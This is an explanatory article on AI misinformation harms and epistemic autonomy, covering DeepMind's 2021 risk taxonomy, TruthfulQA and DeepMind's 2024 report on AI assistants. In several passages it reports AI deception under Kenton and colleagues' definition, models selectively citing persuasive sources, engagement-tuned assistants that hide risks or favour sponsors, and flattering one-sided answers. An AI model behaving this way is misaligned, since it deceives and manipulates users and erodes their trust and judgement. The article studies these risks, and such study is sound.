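# Misinformation Harms and Epistemic Autonomy, from DeepMind's 2021 Taxonomy to AI Agents

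## What are misinformation harms and epistemic autonomy?

Misinformation harms are the damage caused when people believe or act on false or misleading information. Epistemic autonomy ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief) is a person's ability to form, test and revise beliefs using their own judgement, including about whom to trust. The two topics came together when many people began asking AI systems questions. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, listed false and misleading output among the harms of such systems. In 2024 a larger DeepMind group warned that widespread use could also make people more credulous and leave them dependent on a narrower range of information.

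### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers take a very large collection of writing, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the program predict each token from the ones before it. The program does this by computing a probability for each token in its vocabulary, written $P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. To write something new, the model computes the probabilities, draws a token from them, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

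That procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Much writing is accurate, so a true sentence is often a likely continuation. But a false one can be just as likely where the collection repeats an error or barely covers the topic, and the model then produces a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes the process as a random walk from token to token that produces true and false sentences in the same way. The paper also claims that such systems form no beliefs and no model of the world, but this much stronger claim is disputed and isn't needed to explain hallucination.

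After this training, a model mostly just continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. To make an assistant, a product that answers questions and does tasks in conversation, developers first train the model further on example conversations. Then people compare and rate several answers to the same request. A second program learns to predict these ratings, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This training also passes on the limits of the raters' judgement, since a rater who cannot check a claim may simply prefer the answer that reads better.

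Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model before it answers. The model can then use facts newer than its training, and the user may get a link to a source. But the documents can be wrong, and the model can misreport them. Even with retrieval, the user gets one finished answer instead of a search engine's list of documents to judge for themselves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider this change more important than any single error.

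### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive or harm. If an assistant invents a dosage, the result is misinformation, even though nobody meant to mislead the patient. If a propagandist has the same assistant write fifty fake eyewitness reports, the result is disinformation, and the model may have worked exactly as its user wished. Making the model more accurate helps prevent errors like the invented dosage, but it doesn't stop the propagandist from using the model to deceive people.

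"Misleading" matters in both definitions because a correct statement can support a false belief. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) describes Claire, a white woman raised to believe that people of her skin colour are superior, who might now revise that belief. A manipulator could use AI to target her with racist propaganda. But even without anyone's ill intent, an AI system could also show her a real statistical correlation between skin colour and success in her society. If she reads it as a sign of natural superiority, the statistic helps keep her original belief in place.

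### Depending on others without giving up judgement

Nobody can personally check most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt, though he has no evidence for either himself. He then considers a person A, who has evidence for a claim, and a person B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B can rationally believe the claim, even if B could not understand A's evidence. B's reasons are unusual, though, because they concern A and don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. A chain of trust therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

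Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number. Hardwig concludes that anyone who insisted on autonomy "across the board" would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He calls the ideal of always thinking for oneself romantic and unrealistic.

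Hardwig uses "autonomy" to mean self-reliance. Matheson and Lougheed, in the *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, contrast this with accounts on which an autonomous person makes proper use of guidance from others. Matheson develops an account of this second kind in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* through two characters. The Maverick takes nobody's word for anything and so knows very little. The Codependent hands nearly every question to somebody else, including the question of whom to ask. The autonomous person falls between them, judges well when and how to rely on their own thinking and on other people's, and inquires accordingly because they care about the truth.

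Philosophers disagree about how demanding "judging well" should be. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, bases self-government on conscientious reflection. If I conscientiously judge that someone else is likelier than I am to reach the truth, I exercise my autonomy by believing them. Matheson objects that people can do their best and still judge badly. A user who thought hard about whether to trust a fluent but unreliable AI assistant, and then trusted it, would seem to pass Zagzebski's test and fail Matheson's. Matheson also rejects the idea that a source becomes legitimate once a person has made its guidance their own, since victims of indoctrination have done the same.

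Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, would replace the term "autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence". He argues that good thinking in this area is mostly thinking with others or deferring to them, and that praising "autonomy" lends respectability to calls to "do your own research" instead of listening to experts. This looks to me like a dispute more about the label than the ability, and Levy's later work supports that reading. In their October 2026 book, *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy keep the term and argue that any autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people, tools and technology.

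*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines a related idea, epistemic agency, as the ability to bring about epistemic change in a goal-directed way. The change may be narrow, affecting one's own beliefs, or broad, affecting shared knowledge or a community's standards for weighing evidence. Broad agency does not require autonomy. A disciple who works to spread a guru's teachings may change thousands of minds without ever asking whether the guru deserves belief. Software might have this kind of agency too. The paper leaves open whether AI systems have beliefs, and counts a system as an epistemic agent if it shapes the information around it and pursues goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input.

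### Four cases

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant whether ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The correct answer is yes. Ana is a pharmacist. Ben takes lisinopril, knows no pharmacology and has no idea how reliable the assistant is on such questions.

| | The assistant answers "yes" (true) | The assistant answers "no" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana can assess the answer** | She compares it with what she knows and accepts it. | She spots the error and rejects it. |
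| **Ben cannot assess it** | He believes it and asks his doctor about another painkiller. | He believes it, takes ibuprofen for weeks, and his blood pressure may rise. |

Only Ben's false answer leads to a misinformation harm, though Ana might also accept a false answer on a busy day, since her skill protects her only if she uses it. In both of his cases, Ben reads the answer and believes it, so whether he ends up with a true belief depends entirely on the assistant. A more accurate assistant makes the harm rarer, but it doesn't make Ben any better at telling a good answer from a bad one.

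Now suppose the assistant never errs, so it causes no misinformation harms. Ben still has no grounds for his trust, and he would have no way to notice if the company later replaced the assistant with a worse one. Ana, who no longer finds any mistakes, may stop checking and after some years be no better placed than Ben. Experiments would be needed to tell whether people really lose skills like this, but because it is possible, people's autonomy could weaken even with a perfectly accurate assistant.

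A person's judgement can also become more accurate because someone else restricts it. In Matheson and Lougheed's example, a court withholds prejudicial evidence from a juror. She may be more likely to reach the right verdict, but she has had no say in which evidence she considers. Independence can also make a person less accurate, as in the case of the Maverick.

It is harder to say what Ben loses if the answers are always right. Gaultier (2021), in *When is epistemic dependence disvaluable?*, remarks that some forms of dependence clearly seem problematic, but that the problem has proved surprisingly hard to articulate. Part of what he loses may be understanding. Matheson argues that a person can take a fact on someone's word, but to understand it they have to see for themselves how the evidence supports it. Ben knows to avoid ibuprofen but not why, so he cannot work out whether naproxen,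 a related painkiller, raises the same concern. He can ask again, and for many everyday questions that is all anyone wants.

### Is it not rational to defer to a reliable source?

An obvious objection is that Ben is being sensible. If the assistant is more reliable than he is, he should believe it, and worrying about his autonomy amounts to wanting him to have more false beliefs. Hardwig thinks it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the matter, not just be added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" through demonstrated reliability.

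Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about drugs, the assistant is right 95% of the time, Ben's hunches are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If Ben always defers, he is right 95% of the time. The two disagree on 41% of questions, and if Ben follows his own hunch in half of those disagreements, his accuracy falls by about 17 percentage points, to about 78%.

Ben does not know that the figure is 95%. If it were 50% for his kind of question, deferring would leave him worse off than guessing, and he could not tell the difference. One can therefore reply to the objection by granting that it is rational to defer to a reliable source, while adding that the user needs some grounds for thinking the source reliable. Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that an autonomous person may rely on others' judgement but must be ready to give independent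 reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Lange already concedes much of this by requiring that reliability be *demonstrated*.

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues that there is no rational presumption that other people are trustworthy, and that we must learn from observation whom to trust and when. Zagzebski disagrees, arguing that another person's belief always gives me some reason to share it, though possibly a weak one, because consistency requires me to extend to others the trust I place in my own faculties. Her argument depends on the similarity between human minds, so it is doubtful how far it applies to a language model. For AI assistants, Fricker's requirement of a track record seems the safer starting point, even for people who reject it for humans.

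Ben can have good grounds for trusting the assistant without learning pharmacology. He could find out how it performs on independent tests of drug questions, open the leaflet it links to, or ask Ana. He could also consider whether the company behind it profits from a particular answer. Hardwig counts an expert's bias or bad faith among the few things that entitle a layperson not to defer. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree and include both working things out oneself and trusting others for good reason among its typical features. On that view, Ben becomes more autonomous once he has a decent reason for his trust, even though he still relies on others for the pharmacology.

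A source's track record is less helpful in deciding whether to trust it on questions of values. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project contrasts believing that a vaccine is safe because an expert said so with believing, for the same reason, that individual welfare should give way to the community. The second seems much more troubling, and the source's high score on factual tests would not change that.

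Even on factual questions, a person who checks an answer this way still depends on others, and on more of them than before, as Hardwig observes of patients who ask one doctor about another. Ben's check with Ana has some value because she learned pharmacology elsewhere and can disagree with the assistant. If she had typed his question into the same assistant, her answer would have come from the source he was trying to check.

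## How did DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy explain harm from false answers?

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) appeared in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public. Its 23 authors, nearly all at DeepMind, had started work in autumn 2020. The paper describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and economic and environmental damage. It does not weigh these risks against the benefits of language models.

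Each area groups risks that arise in a similar way. Misinformation harms arise when a model gives a high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality text. If a person deliberately uses the model to deceive, the harm belongs under malicious use. If users trust the model too much because it talks like a human, it belongs under human-computer interaction. The table shows the three misinformation risks and the two most closely related risks, with hypothetical examples from the paper.

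| Risk | Area | Example | Status in 2021 | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Misinformation | The model says that people in the UK drive on the right. | Observed | Observed |
| Material harm, e.g. in medicine or law | Misinformation | A user has a sudden headache, nausea and double vision, which can signal an aneurysm. The model blames a hangover. | Observed | Observed |
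| Unethical or illegal acts | Misinformation | A user keeps fighting with their wife. The model cites an invented study in which "physical escalation" helped 65% of couples. | Observed | Merged into material harm |
| Cheaper disinformation | Malicious use | The model writes a fake news story about a vice president's crimes. | Anticipated | Observed |
| Overreliance on a human-like system | Human-computer interaction | The model tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist. | Anticipated | Anticipated |

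The taxonomy calls the risks of material harm and unethical acts "observed", but the evidence it cites shows models producing bad text and doesn't involve anyone who acted on it. For material harm, the main example is a medical chatbot built on OpenAI's model GPT-3. When medical practitioners asked it whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, it answered, "I think you should." For unethical acts, the evidence is that GPT-3 did barely better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour.

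An answer that leaves out something critical can also cause material harm. The topic need not sound dangerous, since a tourist who believes the answer about British roads could cause a crash.

### From likely words to false statements

Weidinger and colleagues trace false answers to the fact that a likely sentence need not be true. They note that much of the text on the web, such as novels, poems and jokes, was never meant as fact. Other text contains honest mistakes or deliberate lies. A model that reproduces all this text faithfully has to give such statements some probability. This is harmless in a story about dragons, but the models of 2021 did not reliably distinguish stories from questions about science.

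Removing every false sentence from the training text would not solve the problem. Suppose the text contains "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", both true. A model trained on it may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat".

A toy model shows why. Imagine a program that predicts each word only from the word before it, and that learns from these two sentences alone. It begins with "Leila" or "Max" equally often, always continues with "owns a", and then picks "car" or "cat" equally often:

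$$P(\text{Leila owns a cat}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The two true sentences also get a probability of 1/4 each. A real language model takes the whole sentence into account, so it would learn that Leila goes with the car if its training text said so often enough. But to be useful, it also has to give some probability to new combinations, and the wording alone does not show which of them are true. Facts that appear only once or twice in the training text are especially hard to get right, a point that a 2025 statistical account of hallucination made precise.

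Frequency and similar wording can also mislead language models. "Pigs fly" is a common phrase but a false statement. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" have opposite meanings but share almost all their words, and Kassner and Schütze found in a 2020 study that two earlier language models, ELMo and BERT, could not reliably tell such pairs apart.

Finally, whether a statement is true can depend on context. "Obama is president" was true in 2010 and false in 2020, and "the sun is shining" depends on where and when someone says it. Training text usually doesn't record these circumstances, so Weidinger and colleagues suggest that there may be a theoretical limit to what a model can learn from text alone. This limit matters less for a finished product, because a developer can give the model today's date and retrieval can fetch a weather report.

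This argument gives good reasons to expect some false statements, but no estimate of how many. Every step is compatible with an error rate of one in a million or one in two, so a hospital could not use the argument to judge whether a particular model is safe to use. Weidinger and colleagues ask how accurate a model should be before anyone deploys it. They suggest stricter requirements where more is at stake, but leave open what the thresholds should be and who should set them.

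### Majority views and old knowledge

A model can also mislead by presenting a common opinion as fact. If most of the training text supports one side of a dispute, the model is likely to give that side's view, and a user may never learn that there is a dispute. Weidinger and colleagues worry that this would strengthen majority views and further marginalize minority perspectives.

They connect this to a measured error called common token bias. In tests on factual questions, GPT-3 often named a common entity such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia. The same might happen with historical accounts, because a correct account may be scarce in the training data if people passed it on by word of mouth, wrote it in a less widely used language, or lost it to censorship. The evidence about place names is solid, but extending it to contested history is an inference.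 The two problems also differ, because better data could correct a wrong place name, while a contested question may have no agreed answer, in which case the model would need to show the disagreement.

A model's knowledge can also go out of date, because the model learns from text collected up to some point and the world then changes. In a 2021 study that the taxonomy cites, Lazaridou and colleagues found that models did worse on text written after their training period. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them on newer text helped.

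### Is a false answer a deception?

Weidinger and colleagues say that when a model causes a user to hold a false belief, this "may be best understood as 'deception'", which threatens personal autonomy. They cite *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper that shares several authors with the taxonomy.

Kenton and colleagues adapt a definition from research on animal signals. An AI system deceives a person if three conditions hold:

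1. The person registers something from the system. It may be a statement, or the system's silence.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if a certain claim were true.
3. The claim is not true.

Kenton and colleagues call a system's falsehood deception only if the system benefits from it, and a higher score on whatever its training rewards can count as a benefit. The system does not need to intend to deceive. If it doesn't benefit, they call the falsehood an error. They separate the two because developers control what training rewards but may never remove every error, since errors have so many causes.

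By this definition, many of the taxonomy's examples are errors rather than deception. A text-prediction model that invents a dosage gains nothing when a patient believes it. The term fits better when developers train an assistant on people's ratings. If raters prefer a confident false answer to an honest "I don't know", training rewards the falsehood. The 2021 report uses "deception" more loosely than its source does, and the 2022 version of the same passage drops the word.

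The 2021 chapter on misinformation makes its claim about autonomy in a single clause and gives no argument for it. The closest thing to one in Kenton and colleagues is their account of manipulation, which covers cases where a system bypasses a person's rational deliberation. But someone can deliberate carefully and still believe a false answer. The chapter also ties the threat to autonomy to false beliefs, so it does not cover a user like Ben, whose assistant is always right but who has no grounds for trusting it.

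### Can a more accurate model be more dangerous?

The taxonomy covers error and trust in separate areas, but one sentence in the 2021 report connects them. It suggests that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people would come to rely heavily on the more accurate model and its rare mistakes could then have worse consequences.

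Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $a$ the share that users accept without checking. If users check at random and checking always exposes an error, the share of all answers that lead to a false belief is $e \times a$. The acceptance rates below are invented to illustrate the claim.

| | Model right 99% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1% | 50% |
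| Answers accepted unchecked | 95% | 1% |
| False beliefs per 1,000 answers | 9.5 | 5 |
| Correct answers accepted unchecked, per 1,000 | 940.5 | 5 |

With these numbers, the more accurate model causes more false beliefs, but only because users of the 50% model check 99 out of 100 answers. If they left 2% unchecked, the 50% model would cause 10 false beliefs per 1,000 answers, which is more than the more accurate model causes. If they left 10% unchecked, it would cause 50. The more accurate model makes a fiftieth as many errors, so it can cause more false beliefs only if its users accept answers unchecked more than fifty times as often. This is impossible once users of the 50% model accept 2% or more of its answers unchecked, because acceptance cannot exceed 100%.

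The claim is more plausible for the total number of false beliefs, because people ask a good model more questions. Say someone asks the bad model five questions a month and accepts 10% of its answers unchecked. That gives 0.25 false beliefs a month. If they ask the good model 100 questions and accept 95% of its answers unchecked, they get 0.95. They may also ask it about more important matters, such as their medicine. A full comparison would also have to include the roughly 94 correct answers they accept each month, and the mistakes of the friend or search engine they would have asked without the model.

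Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) lend some outside support to the idea that users would discount a bad model. They remark in *TruthfulQA* that a deceptive model must give false answers "relatively infrequently", since people would otherwise soon stop trusting it. But they were discussing misuse and did not measure how users respond. Only experiments on overreliance can show how often people accept wrong answers. The assumption about checking may also understate the risk from the accurate model, because its few remaining errors could be the hardest to spot.

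The 2022 version leaves the 99% sentence out of its main text and makes the milder claim that when a model does well on some tasks, users may be more likely to believe its misinformation on others. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require a fiftyfold rise in trust. If Ben's assistant writes excellent emails, he may assume that it is as reliable on drugs, where its error rate could be far higher.

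### What changed in 2022

The 2021 report had already labelled each risk as observed or anticipated. The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, June 2022), moved the anticipated risks into short subsections of their own and discussed evidence and safeguards for each observed risk. It also changed disinformation from anticipated to observed, although the 2021 report already included evidence for it, such as a blog post that a student generated with GPT-3 and that reached the top of the website Hacker News. The change seems to reflect a different way of applying the label more than new cases.

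For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues now name several safeguards:

- **References in the answer.** The model cites a source for its statements, as in GopherCite, a DeepMind system.
- **Retrieval.** OpenAI's WebGPT, for instance, searched the web.
- **Updating.** The model goes on learning as the world changes.
- **Norms and institutions.** The field agrees on standards of truthfulness and on ways to uphold them.
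- **No answer.** The model returns a blank response on sensitive topics such as medicine.

The taxonomy also lists careful release and larger models as safeguards. In the calculation above, retrieval and updating should lower the error rate, $e$. References mainly lower $a$, and only if users open them. A blank response prevents the false belief, but Ben then learns nothing about his painkiller. None of the technical safeguards clearly helps when a model presents majority views as fact, because documents from the web may well repeat those views.

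*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many earlier lists of AI risks, used this version as the starting point for its own categories, partly because this version and its related papers were among the most cited works in the review.

### Would larger models have solved the problem?

Weidinger and colleagues concluded in 2021 that making models larger would not be enough to "fully" resolve the problem of false statements. The most striking evidence at the time came from TruthfulQA, a test that Lin and colleagues had published three months earlier. It was designed to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. A larger model should make fewer multiplication errors, which come from learning too little from the training text, but it might repeat more popular myths because it has learned that text better.

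The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried these questions on the largest version of GPT-3, threw out those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" passes. The researchers therefore also scored whether each answer was informative.

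The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
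|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Small models scored well partly by saying little, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, shown in the last column, did not fall steadily with size. The 58% came from the largest GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers. Those instructions raised its share of truthful answers from 20% to 58%, but the share that were also informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so most of the gain came from noncommittal answers.

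Evasion does not fully explain the result, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities that a model gave to true and false answers. The selection of questions against GPT-3 does not fully explain it either, since a separate family of models, GPT-Neo/J, showed a similar decline. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do. That fits the idea that the larger models were repeating common misconceptions.

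The trend reversed almost at once. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, came out in the same month as the taxonomy and reports that larger Gopher models did better on the multiple-choice questions, though this may partly be because the model saw all the options in this set-up. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models and also found improvement at the largest sizes, but it was slow. A simple extrapolation for InstructGPT, a GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, gave a score of only 48% at $10^{20}$ parameters, a figure they warned against taking seriously. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, scored 43.6% without any worked examples, against 29.5% for Gopher. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but had learned from more than four times as much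 text. Better learning from ordinary text had improved the score, whereas the theory of imitative falsehoods would suggest the opposite.

A likely reason is that the web contains corrections as well as myths. A model that learns the text better picks up both, and which one it produces depends on the prompt and on later training. A comparison in Lin and colleagues' added results supports this explanation. Larger versions of a model from the AI company Anthropic were less truthful than smaller ones when they only predicted text. After its developers trained the model to behave as if it had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, truthfulness increased with size among the largest versions.

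So the pessimistic reading of TruthfulQA, that larger models would keep getting worse, was wrong. The taxonomy's own prediction has held up, but it was cautious, since a few persistent errors are enough to confirm it. By 2022 the authors had softened it to "likely" and noted that larger models were on balance better at factual questions. Models have become far more capable since then and still hallucinate. But today's assistants don't isolate the effect of size, because their developers also train them on human feedback and often add retrieval. TruthfulQA is now of limited use for testing the prediction because its questions and answers have been public since 2021, and newer models may have learned them in training.

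## What did DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants add?

The 2021 taxonomy mostly considered a single answer, in which a model states something false and a user believes it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, April 2024) examines what happens when millions of people use the same assistant every day. Its 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research, include Laura Weidinger, who led the taxonomy. They define an advanced AI assistant as an agent that takes requests in ordinary language, then plans and carries out a series of actions for the user.

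Gabriel and colleagues think such an assistant could become people's main route to the internet. A user would ask it for the news and get a summary fitted to their interests, instead of opening a newspaper's website. Someone curious about string theory would have the assistant write an explanation rather than look for an existing one. The news summary could be correct in every line and still give the reader a lopsided picture of the day, which measuring its error rate would not detect. Gabriel and colleagues criticize an "evaluation gap" in which most tests examine the model alone and few examine its effects on users or on society.

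Much of this was prediction. The authors call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics" and describe many of their claims as conjectures that need testing.

### The four risks

Chapter 16, which Nahema Marchal and five co-authors wrote, sets out four risks from misinformation.

**Credulous users.** People believe a claim more readily when it comes from a friend or relative. Developers can design assistants to win similar trust, and some users already treat them as friends or partners. These users may stop judging each claim and accept it because the assistant made it. Understanding how an assistant works also matters, because a user who has no idea how it summarises a document cannot guess where the summary is likely to go wrong.

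The report's chapter on trust complicates this account. It cites a review of experiments in which trust in AI software, as opposed to robots, started high and fell with use, perhaps because people had expected too much. But friendly, personalised behaviour tended to raise trust, and could even make up for poor reliability. So using an assistant for a long time may not by itself make people credulous, though its friendly manner might.

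**Entrenched views.** Training an assistant on people's ratings rewards answers that people like. If the assistant can also draw on a user's past behaviour, it can learn what that user likes, which may include hearing that they are right. Without anyone intending it, the assistant then gives one-sided answers, the user takes them as confirmation, and later corrections have less effect. Gabriel and colleagues add that people might hand over their political choices, first asking the assistant for election information, then for advice, and eventually having it vote for them. Citizens who did this could lose the ability and the wish to argue about politics.

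Assistants can pollute shared knowledge because they make it easy to fill the web with plausible text of doubtful quality. Readers then find it harder to pick out reliable sources, and some may start to doubt true information as well as false. The problem could reinforce itself, because people may rely more on assistants for information as the open web becomes harder to use, although an assistant with retrieval draws on the same web.

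**Covert influence campaigns.** A propagandist who had compromised an assistant could use its daily conversations to nudge voters a little at a time. People who hear a false claim repeatedly are more likely to believe it, partly because it seems that everyone else does, and a correction may not fully undo the effect. Outsiders would struggle to notice the campaign because the conversations are private and the assistant writes new text for each one. As evidence that models can produce such material, the chapter cites a 2023 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate got a model to write "persuasive misinformation" in 78 of 100 attempts. The test did not measure whether anyone believed it.

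### What the report says about autonomy

The influence chapter uses the phrase "cognitive autonomy" once, when discussing manipulation, but "epistemic autonomy" does not appear there or in the chapters on trust and misinformation. Like Kenton and colleagues, the chapter treats manipulation mainly as bypassing a person's reasoning, whereas giving someone reasons generally respects their autonomy. One example of manipulation is a fitness assistant that developers have trained to maximise engagement and that doesn't mention the dangers of too much exercise. The chapter also warns that quick answers could erode people's critical thinking. Unlike the 2021 taxonomy's remark on autonomy, these concerns extend to an assistant whose answers are all true.

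The trust chapter comes closest to Ben's problem. It separates competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do the job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant and its developer are acting in the user's interest. A user can be right about one and wrong about the other. In the chapter's example, someone thinks of their assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Ben's assistant could likewise be accurate about drug interactions and still steer him towards a sponsor's painkiller.

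Gabriel and colleagues want developers to publish precise claims about what their assistants can do, with evidence that outsiders can check. Users with more evidence need to take less on trust, and Ben would have the grounds he lacks. But the chapter's goal is "well-calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches what the assistant can do and whose interests it serves. Ben's trust could be well calibrated by luck, so calibration alone would not satisfy Fricker, who requires a track record, or Scanlon, who requires independent reasons.

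### Can information become more uniform and more fragmented at once?

The section with "homogenised information environments" in its heading has only one sentence on the subject, which warns that reliance on assistants risks "homogenising the type of information and ideas people encounter online". The warning is about what people encounter, not what they believe, since two people can read the same article and disagree about it. The chapter then leaves this point out of its list of four risks. The report's conclusion also mentions a possible "homogenising effect on values" across cultures, with Western values at an advantage. Later studies would have to measure whether people's beliefs have become more alike.

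The same chapter predicts that personalised assistants could worsen "epistemic fragmentation", in which people hold conflicting pictures of reality and don't engage with each other's beliefs. Gabriel and colleagues do not explain how this fits with homogenisation, and the two predictions look contradictory. They can both hold, however, because variety has two parts. Let $X$ be the political slant of an item that somebody reads, from negative (left) to positive (right), and let $G$ be the reader's political group. Then

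$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid G)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid G])$$

The first term on the right is the variety of what people read within each group, and the second is the distance between the groups. The table gives invented figures for two groups of equal size.

| | Before assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant, left-wing readers | −1 | −1.5 |
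| Average slant, right-wing readers | +1 | +1.5 |
| Variance within each group | 4 | 1 |
| Variance between groups | 1 | 2.25 |
| Total variance | 5 | 3.25 |

Total variety falls by about a third (homogenisation), while the groups move further apart (fragmentation). If slant follows a normal distribution in each group, the share of left-wing readers' items that lean right drops from 31% to 7%.

The two trends can also affect different features of an answer. If an assistant answers everyone in the same style and from the same ten websites, but adjusts its political conclusions to suit each user, then style and sources become uniform while conclusions diverge. Both trends cannot occur on the same measure among the same people. For example, if everybody gets an identical answer about a tax proposal, that answer cannot divide them.

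Which trend dominates therefore depends partly on the assistant's design. Heavy personalisation tends to fragment the information people get, while using one model that treats all users alike tends to make it more uniform. A developer who limits personalisation to stop views from becoming entrenched may well increase that uniformity.

### The proposed safeguards

The chapter proposes technical and policy measures, and has doubts about nearly all of them.

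| Safeguard | Proposal | Reservation in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Limited functions | Stop assistants from expressing political opinions, and filter requests and answers. | This works in the short term, but models may develop new abilities and pursue goals nobody specified. |
| Detection | Identify AI-made content with classifiers and watermarks. | People can evade the tools, which do badly on short texts and languages other than English. Developers cannot control how others use open models. |
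| Less personalisation | Keep users from getting a biased view of public issues. | Limiting an assistant's memory may make it less useful. |
| Prompts for critical thinking | Encourage users to pause, reflect and vary their sources. | Without clear transparency, the prompts could undermine users' autonomy. |
| Citation and fact-checking | Have assistants cite sources for factual claims and judge how trustworthy those sources are. | On some topics good sources barely exist, and a model may pick sources for their persuasiveness. |
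| Use restrictions | Ban campaigning, lobbying and malicious uses through licences and terms of service. | Critics say that similar bans on political adverts favoured incumbents. Enforcement requires knowing who is responsible. |
| Transparency | Label AI content, disclose bots, and report harms and the make-up of the group of raters. | Critics say that a Californian law on disclosing bots lacks enforcement. |
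| Public education | Teach people how assistants work and how to check what they say. | Researchers still need to test whether this helps against personalised assistants. |

According to footnote 12, listing sources may not be enough in future, because an advanced model "may selectively choose sources that it believes humans will find persuasive". Ordinary training could produce this behavior. If raters prefer answers with impressive references, a model gets a higher score by citing three famous hospitals that support its answer and omitting a recent trial that contradicts it. Checking that each citation supports its sentence might not reveal the problem, so someone would have to look for evidence the model left out.

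Test results supported the doubts about detection. An OpenAI classifier correctly flagged 26% of AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a teacher ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag about 26 of those and 81 of the human-written essays, so about three in four flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy in July 2023, nine months before the report appeared.

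On education, Gabriel and colleagues recommend teaching critical thinking instead of just telling people that AI can deceive them. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that support this advice. Participants read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Debunking the article's content afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the warning and debunking together removed it completely. A general warning can therefore make people more suspicious of accurate answers without protecting them from a specific false one. Debunking is also limited, because someone must first notice the false claim, and few outsiders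 see what an assistant tells a user in private.

### Are fears about AI misinformation overblown?

Some researchers think the concern is exaggerated. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) examines three common fears about how generative AI will affect misinformation, namely that it will increase its quantity, quality and personalization.

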